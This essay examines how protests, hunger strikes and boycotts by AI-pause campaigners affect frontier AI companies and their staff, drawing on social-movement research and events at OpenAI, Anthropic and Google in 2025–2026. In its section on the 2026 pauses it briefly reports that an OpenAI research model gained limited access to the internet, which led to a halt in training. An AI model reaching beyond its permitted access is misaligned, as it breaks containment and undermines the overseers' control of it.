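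These studies measured people's anger about their own cause. They don't show how employees respond when a stranger is angry at them, and they measured intentions, which people often fail to carry out. Still, campaigners probably shouldn't expect a speech that stirs a crowd to also move a sympathetic engineer. The fear in these studies was fear of the employer, so how much it matters at an AI company depends on how that company treats people who speak up.

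### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees got worrying new evidence about this on 1 October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three denied wrongdoing a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

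Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

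Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and a safety researcher can break a sensible rule. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the three shared, so it is hard for their former colleagues to know what would get them fired too. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the three as worrying that communications about their dismissal had left those colleagues "afraid to speak", which could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

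Employees have only limited legal protection if they speak up. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some AI safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or their managers. It doesn't clearly protect someone who talks to a private evaluator, let alone a protester.

Nothing suggests the protests had anything to do with the dismissals. Complaints about silence at OpenAI also predate most of the protests there. In August 2024, two months before Stop AI planned its first sit-in, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, which he blamed on the growing influence of OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams. Hostile protests may make a company more suspicious of contact with outsiders, but companies can evidently frighten their staff even when there are no protests.

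### What a protest might do for worried staff

Michaël Trazzi made the opposite case when Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic in 2025. He argued that many of its employees cared about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would start more debate among them than he would at a company where fewer people did. Trazzi also believed that safety-conscious staff had been one of the two main pressures on Anthropic over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024. (The other was Amazon, a large investor.)

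Some anecdotal evidence suggests that staff do respond. During his hunger strike in London, Trazzi reported support from passers-by who worked at Google DeepMind and talked with at least two sympathetic employees there. Elliot Callender said that several Anthropic employees he met during his fast in November 2026 were receptive to his appeals, according to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026). But hunger strikers would like to believe that staff are receptive, and most people are polite to someone who is fasting. The employees who stopped to talk were also probably the most sympathetic ones.

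A critic of Trazzi's hunger strike argued that some people at DeepMind already thought extinction very likely, so their sympathy was no surprise. He doubted that they would do anything differently. A protest achieves something among insiders only if it leads someone who had been silent to ask a question in a meeting, sign something or refuse a task, and there seems to be no record of this happening.

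Amodei reportedly pleaded with staff to stop listening to outside activists. This is the best indirect evidence that staff were paying attention, since he would have had little reason to say it if none of them were. But leaders also say such things to unite staff against outside critics, so the plea provides some support for both sides.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has less patience with the worry about alienating people. In a post about effective altruism, a movement many AI safety researchers have ties to, she complained of a "serious courage problem". She wrote that she was disappointed by people's fear, not by their having a different theory of how to bring about change. Someone who shares her view could add that an ally who gives up on preventing extinction because of a rude banner would never have helped much. That seems too harsh on a junior employee with a visa and a mortgage, but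 reasonable about a senior researcher who could quickly find another job.

Insiders and outsiders can also help each other by doing different things. A 2016 review by Forrest Briscoe and Abhinav Gupta of activism in and around organisations compared the two. Employees know more than outsiders about how their organisation works, but they depend on it and have more to lose. E-International Relations' *Why Do Some Social Movements Succeed While Others Fail?* draws on this research to explain why people who don't fear reprisals are more likely to use disruptive tactics. Insiders tend to fit their arguments to the organisation, work through their networks and appeal to the values of whoever makes the decision. The article's example is the campaign for gay rights at work. NEOMA Business School describes research in France on employees and outside groups that coordinated their roles.

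According to AAWA, an American association of animal welfare professionals, Briscoe has also said that persuasion, rather than disruption, produced 90 per cent of the workplace changes his research examined. This doesn't mean that persuasion works better, because employees may try it more often. If they try persuasion nineteen times for every time they try disruption, it could account for 90 per cent of the successes and still have a lower success rate.

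After the October dismissals, few employees will want to coordinate with protesters, but they don't need to. When a crowd outside demands that the company shut down, an employee who proposes an extra month of safety testing looks moderate, and she can truthfully say she has never spoken to the crowd.

### The scientists who hid their work

The most detailed study of how an accused industry responds internally is *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009), which traced how a movement against genetic engineering affected six German drug companies in the 1980s. It drew on newspapers, company reports, activists' newsletters, and interviews with 18 executives, scientists, lobbyists and activists. The activists had no seats on the companies' boards and didn't get the law they wanted, so they could only have affected the companies by other means.

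The movement won over almost no one inside the companies. Executives rejected its claims in private as well as in public, and public relations departments organised the counter-attack. Workers' representatives saw the activists as a threat to jobs. These reactions are what we would expect if groups defend themselves when attacked.

The movement still weakened biotechnology in the firms it targeted. Executives who championed the technology risked looking besieged, which made their colleagues reluctant to back them. Scientists became ambivalent about work that had once earned them respect. A former head of research told Weber and colleagues that his company sent people to its US laboratory, but they came back not wanting to do biotechnology in Germany. Some of his scientists didn't tell their children what they worked on, because the children's teachers would criticise it.

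Other insiders found the accusations useful. Chemists whose skills the new methods might make obsolete could cite the public's moral objections without sharing them, and so could executives who wanted the money for their own divisions. An accusation may therefore divide a company even if nobody inside sympathizes with the activists, as long as some people there have their own reasons to oppose the project.

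The damage was greatest at large, diversified companies such as Hoechst and Bayer. Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim, which specialised in drugs, launched new biotechnology products. Their leaders were more united behind the technology, but activists had also targeted the two companies less, and both were based in more conservative places. With only six firms to compare, it is hard to say which of these differences mattered most.

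OpenAI and Anthropic look more like the specialists. They have no other business into which a nervous board could move money, and nearly everyone who joins them believes that advanced AI is coming. Google and Meta have other profitable businesses, as Hoechst did, but both have staked so much on AI that an executive who wanted to pull back would struggle to find allies.

The German case is a poor test of whether accusation drives away sympathisers, because the drug companies had so few sympathisers to lose. It also suggests that accusation, if it works, may only move the work abroad. Hoechst's board decided in 1988 to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany, and Bayer set up production in Berkeley, California. That may have satisfied people who feared a leak from the local plant, but moving a dangerous AI project abroad would not make anybody safer from extinction.

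### What happens if the worried people leave?

In March 2026, protesters outside OpenAI chanted "Quit your job!" Such pressure could reduce the share of staff who are worried about catastrophe. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 staff are worried, and the job becomes so disreputable that 10 of them leave while everyone else stays. Then 20 of the remaining 90 are worried, and their share has fallen from 30 per cent to about 22 per cent.

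Employees who already worry about their company's work would plausibly leave first, because an accusation hurts people more when they half believe it. The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar pattern in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation loses the complaints that might have improved it.

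The result also depends on whom the company hires and who else leaves.

| After 10 worried staff leave | Worried staff | All staff | Worried share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company replaces nobody | 20 | 90 | 22% |
| It hires 10 people who aren't worried | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| It hires 10 people, of whom 3 are worried | 23 | 100 | 23% |
| It replaces nobody, and 23 unworried staff leave too | 20 | 67 | 30% |

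Stigma would also have to drive out about a third of the unworried staff to keep the ratio of worried to unworried staff the same. The company would then have lost about a third of its workforce, which campaigners for a pause would probably count as a success.

A smaller share of worried employees is a loss only if those who left were using their position to make the company safer, or would have. If the 10 who left ran safety tests, or would have refused to approve a reckless release, the company is more dangerous without them. If they spent their days making models more capable and kept their fears to themselves, their departure might slow the company slightly without setting the campaigners back.

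How many worried employees speak up can also matter more than how many there are. Suppose only 5 of the original 30 ever objected to anything. If the accusation drives out 10 of the quiet ones but persuades 5 others to object, the company has fewer worried staff but twice as many dissenters. If it instead drives out those 10 and frightens the original 5 into silence, the company has fewer worried staff and no dissenters.

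Some people who leave an AI company go to work for another one. By August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the preceding months, according to Fortune (2024). Jan Leike and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, both went to Anthropic, another frontier company. Schulman later helped to start a further AI company, Thinking Machines. Kokotajlo went on to lead a group that publishes forecasts about AI, where he can speak freely. For campaigners who want fewer people building frontier AI, Kokotajlo's move was a much better outcome than the other two.

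None of these three seems to have left because of protesters. Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" was about his employer. The example of the 100 staff therefore describes what might happen if AI jobs became as embarrassing as biotechnology jobs were in Frankfurt, and there is no good evidence that they have.

Campaigners can lower the risk of driving away sympathetic employees by choosing carefully whom they accuse. In 2025, Reichstadter called on Anthropic's employees, as well as its managers and directors, to stop their "reckless actions". Trazzi, by contrast, directs his demand for a conditional pause at the chief executives. An engineer can support that demand without admitting wrongdoing, and can ask at a staff meeting why the company hasn't agreed to it.

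## Does public accusation change what AI companies do?

An engineer's question at a staff meeting or a crowd outside the company's door achieves something only if the company then changes its behavior. How likely that is depends partly on which company campaigners accuse, and they consider more than which one is worst.

### Who gets accused

In *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, Baron and Diermeier (2007) model an activist campaign as bargaining. The activist makes a demand, promises a reward such as praise if the company agrees, and threatens harm such as bad publicity if it refuses. The company agrees if meeting the demand costs no more than the combined value of the reward and the avoided harm. For example, it would refuse a demand that costs $10 million if praise is worth $2 million and the campaign can do $7 million of damage.

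Some companies in the model never give in, and the activist knows only how likely each one is to respond. Threatening a responsive company takes little effort, because the activist has to carry out the threat only if the company refuses. Activists therefore prefer companies that are more likely to respond, and threaten them with greater harm. In a simple version, the size of the best threat is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that the company is responsive. Raising that chance from 50 to 80 per cent makes the threatened harm four times as large. Activists also demand more of a company that already behaves better. Baron and Diermeier concluded that companies have a reason to look tougher than they are.

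Tim Bartley and Curtis Child (2014) studied 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear companies and found that the anti-sweatshop movement accused about 40 of them between 1993 and 2000. Allowing for size, companies that invested heavily in advertising or branding had more than twice the odds of being accused, and companies that other businesses admired had nearly 2.5 times the odds. Activists scrutinised Liz Claiborne but not Tultex, which used a Mexican factory much like one of Liz Claiborne's suppliers but had invested little in its brands. Bartley said in Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014) that large companies with prominent brands and good reputations were "nearly guaranteed to be a target".

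Bartley and Child did not measure how badly each company's suppliers treated their workers, so they can't show that activists overlooked the worst offenders. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, Bartley even suspected that the companies that owned brands but no factories were "more ruthless than the others". A link to social responsibility did not, by itself, clearly make a company more likely to be targeted. *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* (Abito, Diermeier and Besanko, 2019) predicted that activists choosing between industries would tend to pick the company whose reputation was weaker or the one more sensitive to reputational harm. Sensitivity is probably the better guide, because a company with a bad reputation may not care about it.

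### Why Anthropic?

Anthropic has more to lose than most of its rivals from looking careless, because its reputation for caution helps it recruit. When Guido Reichstadter began his hunger strike there in 2025, Michaël Trazzi agreed that Anthropic was more safety-conscious than its competitors but still defended the choice of target. His reasons included its sympathetic staff and what seemed a better chance of meeting its leaders. Stop AI had also already got into trouble at OpenAI, which he thought would have removed Reichstadter sooner. And Dario Amodei had talked so much about AI's dangers that acting against a hunger striker would make him look inconsistent. These are all reasons to expect a response from Anthropic, as the model predicts.

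One objection is that this punishes a company for being better than its rivals. Anthropic scored well above xAI and Meta in the Future of Life Institute's index, yet neither xAI nor Meta seems to have had a hunger striker outside. An executive at xAI could reasonably conclude that a poor reputation for safety helps a company avoid protests. Trazzi hoped the strike would spread to other companies, and it spread to Google DeepMind, which wasn't the most careless company either.

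By November 2026 campaigners had a better reason to choose Anthropic. Davis reports that the company had disclosed in its filing to go public that its technology had passed a threshold requiring precautions against recursive self-improvement. Someone who fears recursive self-improvement above all should go to the company that seems closest to it, however careful that company is.

In the model, a company also fights if it expects the activist to follow any concession with further demands, because giving in then gains it little. Choosing a better target won't fix this problem. PauseAI openly calls for a moratorium, and Stop AI wants OpenAI closed, so a safety report won't end either group's campaign. Companies have more reason to agree to a limited demand from campaigners they trust to stop once it is met.

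### What protests do to ordinary companies

Brayden King and Sarah Soule (2007) measured how investors reacted to 342 protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990, all covered by the *New York Times*. They compared each company's share returns with those expected from its past performance and the wider market. From twenty days before a protest to five days after it, returns were about 1 per cent lower than expected. When King and Soule left out protests that coincided with other important news about the company, such as an acquisition, the shortfall was 0.4 per cent.

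More newspaper coverage was associated with bigger losses, at about 0.1 percentage points for each extra paragraph. Neither the number of protesters nor a boycott made a detectable difference. King told BYU, his university at the time, that the best weapon of the discontented "little guy" was "the media giving the story a lot of space".

That is encouraging for a lone hunger striker, but other results are less so. Protests about workers' or consumers' complaints did more damage than protests about other issues. Companies that had already been in the news a lot lost less, perhaps because investors already knew most of what there was to know about them, and few companies are in the news more than OpenAI. Across 7,729 campaign events that American companies faced between 2010 and 2015, the average loss was only 0.1 per cent.

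Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public, and 0.1 per cent of that is $1.5 billion. A company might well publish a report to avoid losing that much, but it would not stop building frontier AI, because stopping could cost it most of the $1.5 trillion. The protesters at Anthropic's door on its first day of trading don't seem to have worried investors, since the shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price, according to the Associated Press.

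King (2011) says the usual explanation for why protests work is that they disrupt the resources and routines a target depends on. The Greensboro sit-ins drove away regular customers. One Woolworth's manager estimated that they cost his store about $200,000, and the stores eventually agreed to serve Black customers. Blocking a doorway at OpenAI doesn't turn away customers, because they use ChatGPT online.

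In research on boycotts published in 2008, King found that media attention helped the boycotters and that companies gave in more readily when their reputations or sales were already declining. Nike was in that position in 1998, when its chief executive admitted that its products had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime and arbitrary abuse". He promised a higher minimum age for factory workers and outside monitoring. Nike could make those changes and keep selling shoes. A frontier AI company can likewise publish better safety reports and keep building AI, but a permanent halt would end its main business.

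### Google's safety reports

Google improved its safety reports after campaigners accused it over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the campaigners seem to have caused only part of the improvement. Google published the long technical report in June 2025, two months before the British lawmakers' letter, and Nolan notes that Google had said in May that it would publish one with the final version. Google's answer about the British government's institute is better evidence that accusation works, because it came after months of silence and on the day the letter appeared. It's hard to think of another reason for answering that day, although the lawmakers got only some information that Google already had.

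Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. This time it published a model card and a dangerous-capabilities report at launch. It named several outside testers and said it had given the British institute early access. This was close to what the lawmakers had asked for, although Google does not seem to have promised a timetable for later models.

In between, Google had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers safety reporting, and California had passed its law requiring large developers to publish safety information. Google's lawyers would have wanted fuller and earlier reports even without the mock trial outside DeepMind. But neither the code nor the law required Google to give a British institute early access, so the accusation may have played a larger part in that.

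### The boycott of ChatGPT

The QuitGPT boycott began in early February 2026 over politics. Geo News (2026) reported that its supporters objected to donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the US immigration enforcement agency's use of a ChatGPT-based tool to screen résumés. The boycott grew much larger after 27 February, when OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, hours after Anthropic had refused a similar deal.

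According to Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. From then until 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days.

Sam Altman and other executives spent that weekend defending the deal, Fortune (2026) reported. By Monday night Altman had admitted that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that OpenAI was adding an explicit ban on using its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans. FOX 10 Phoenix's *OpenAI revising Pentagon contract; CEO Altman admits 'sloppy' deal* adds that intelligence agencies would need further approval to use the AI. QuitGPT didn't rally at OpenAI's headquarters until Tuesday afternoon, so the rally itself can't have caused the change, though the prospect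 of it may have helped.

This is probably the best example of public accusation changing what an AI company did. The complaint was specific, and customers could act on it at once. OpenAI was also vulnerable in the way King described, because ChatGPT was losing ground to Google's Gemini, as Fortune (2026) had reported in early February. In December, visits to ChatGPT's website fell by nearly 6 per cent, while visits to Gemini's rose by 28 per cent.

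But the boycott was only one source of pressure. Journalists and some OpenAI staff were also unhappy, and Anthropic's refusal made the deal look worse. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that QuitGPT's Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers after the news, which is few for a movement said to have led millions of people to delete ChatGPT. Many people may have left because they admired Anthropic, without ever having heard of QuitGPT. OpenAI also gave campaigners only part of what they wanted, and there is no sign that its executives agreed to stop their political donations.

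The boycott didn't stop OpenAI from growing. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February and about 1.2 billion in December. The reported number of paying subscribers doubled from 50 million to 100 million, but only the later figure includes business plans, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news report by DoNews, gives more than 9 million paying business users in February. Adding them to the earlier figure makes the increase about 70 per cent. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott, but these totals can't show whether it would have.

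Even by its own count, QuitGPT was never large enough to threaten OpenAI. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported its March claim that more than 2.5 million people had taken part, including those who only shared the news. If all of them had quit, OpenAI would have lost less than 0.3 per cent of its users. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* estimated that OpenAI would lose $10 million a month if 10 million people left, 500,000 of them paying subscribers. That is $120 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of the roughly $30 billion OpenAI hoped to earn in 2026.

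Campaigners probably can't claim credit for OpenAI's later troubles. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion between September and November, a fifth less than the company had hoped. The insiders he cites blame the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2.

Even a much more successful boycott would have done little to reduce the risk of extinction. Euronews (2026) reported that QuitGPT urged people to switch to other AI assistants. Many seem to have chosen Claude, so their money helped another frontier company build more capable models.

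### What the hunger strikers got

Reichstadter asked Anthropic to stop developing frontier AI, and it didn't. In 2025, Trazzi asked for less, a public promise to stop if rivals did, and has come closer to getting it. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused, and he said he thought so.

Anthropic went somewhat further in June. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reports that it advocated a pause if several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop on the same conditions. Trazzi's marchers had demanded almost the same thing outside Anthropic less than three months earlier.

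Anthropic had other reasons to say this, despite the striking resemblance. It reported that Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's software, and warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive before most institutions were ready. It had also filed confidentially to sell shares the week before, and some observers suspected it of trying to generate excitement about its technology. The idea of a coordinated pause also long predated the march.

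Neither statement is the commitment that Trazzi wants, and both were easy to make. Companies are likely to grant demands for such statements first. Elliot Callender made harder demands in November and got much less. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked about Callender's hunger strike, and it does not seem to have met any of his conditions since.

### The pauses of 2026

Frontier AI companies temporarily slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. The announcement came eight days after students occupied the lobby of the building that houses its Washington lobbying office, and four days after the protest at its Bellevue office.

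The Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI had disclosed the month before, is a more likely cause of the pause than pressure from the students. They had been demanding that politicians reject technology companies' money, which has nothing to do with reinforcement learning. Axios reported the pause in an article about OpenAI rewriting its safety rules.

OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. When OpenAI resumed, it cut frontier training off from the live internet and set up a central system for halting models quickly. These are sensible responses to a containment failure, and OpenAI could have arrived at them without protesters suggesting them.

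Anthropic's delay looks more like a response to protest. On 30 November, eleven days after the blockade and a week into Callender's hunger strike, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model.) He said the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

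When an AI company announces a change soon after a protest, the timing is weak evidence that the protest caused it. If campaigners protested at a company every 30 days, about 14 of every 30 days would fall within two weeks after a protest, so nearly half of the company's announcements would too, even if the protests had no effect. Campaigners also choose times when AI is in the news, such as during a share sale or after an accident, and companies are likely to announce changes at the same times.

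The companies' own explanations can't settle the question either. A company that admits to giving in will attract more demands, as Baron and Diermeier pointed out, so Amodei would have had a reason not to mention the protesters even if they had influenced him.

The hunger strike does not appear to have caused the six-week delay. The delay meets none of Callender's conditions, and he was still fasting two days after the announcement. Amodei's reported remarks to staff before the blockade also suggest that he was already thinking about slowing down.

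Campaigners can also argue that years of accusation have made executives more willing to pause when something goes wrong. That may be true, since a company that expects the public to call it reckless has more reason to stop after an accident than one that expects nobody to notice. But this influence would be spread over years and across every company, leaving no unaccused company for comparison. Internal emails, perhaps produced in one of the lawsuits, would be better evidence than the timing of accusations and pauses.

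If protesters did win the delay, it gained them little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues.

### Companies that push back

Accusation can also lead a company to fight its accusers. NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI, during its litigation with Elon Musk, had sent legal demands for documents to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that was supporting California's AI safety bill, said that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home during dinner. OpenAI sought his private messages about the bill, among other things.

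OpenAI replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that it was fair to ask who was funding the group. That is a reasonable question but a weak justification for demanding messages about a state law. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. The subpoenas took up small organisations' time, left them with legal fees, and brought OpenAI more bad publicity.

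Political spending is harder to describe as retaliation. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York, so the backers were evidently more worried about a legislator than about protesters. Financial News' *ChatGPT boycott spreads in the U.S* (2026) reports that news of OpenAI executives' donations helped the boycott to spread, so in that case the spending provoked the accusation. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that favours AI safeguards.

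A company can also reveal less so that critics have less to quote. According to Nolan, Meta's 2025 model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Llama 4 came out months before the mock trial and the lawmakers' letter, so those accusations can't explain the short card. Meta may have thought that few customers would care.

### Accusation through a third party

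Campaigners have often had more success when someone with more authority repeated their accusation. Google, for example, answered the question about the British institute only when parliamentarians asked. A company can ignore a protester more safely than it can ignore a legislator who may soon vote on how to regulate it.

The US Federal Trade Commission has more direct power. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that used a voluntary commitment to win customers and then broke it might face legal consequences. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry that began that summer. The commission reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month.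 Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

No public evidence shows that campaigners prompted the inquiry, and the Hugging Face hack is again a more likely cause. Campaigners also can't control what a regulator does with an accusation. The Trump administration had moved to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the Pentagon dispute, and Nolan reports that the president's adviser David Sacks had accused the company of using safety rules to slow its rivals. An inquiry might make companies more careful, but it might also lead them to report fewer incidents.

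The most encouraging precedent for campaigners is the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island. In the 1970s most people on the island supported the plan to build it. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, protesters persuaded many of them that nobody could evacuate the island in an emergency. The county and the state then refused to approve an evacuation plan, and in 1989 the company gave up a finished plant that had cost more than $5 billion. Shoreham had not injured anyone, so the protesters had won with an accusation about a future disaster. But they could point to a real accident elsewhere, and the company needed a licence to operate the plant, whereas no American AI company needs one to train a frontier model.
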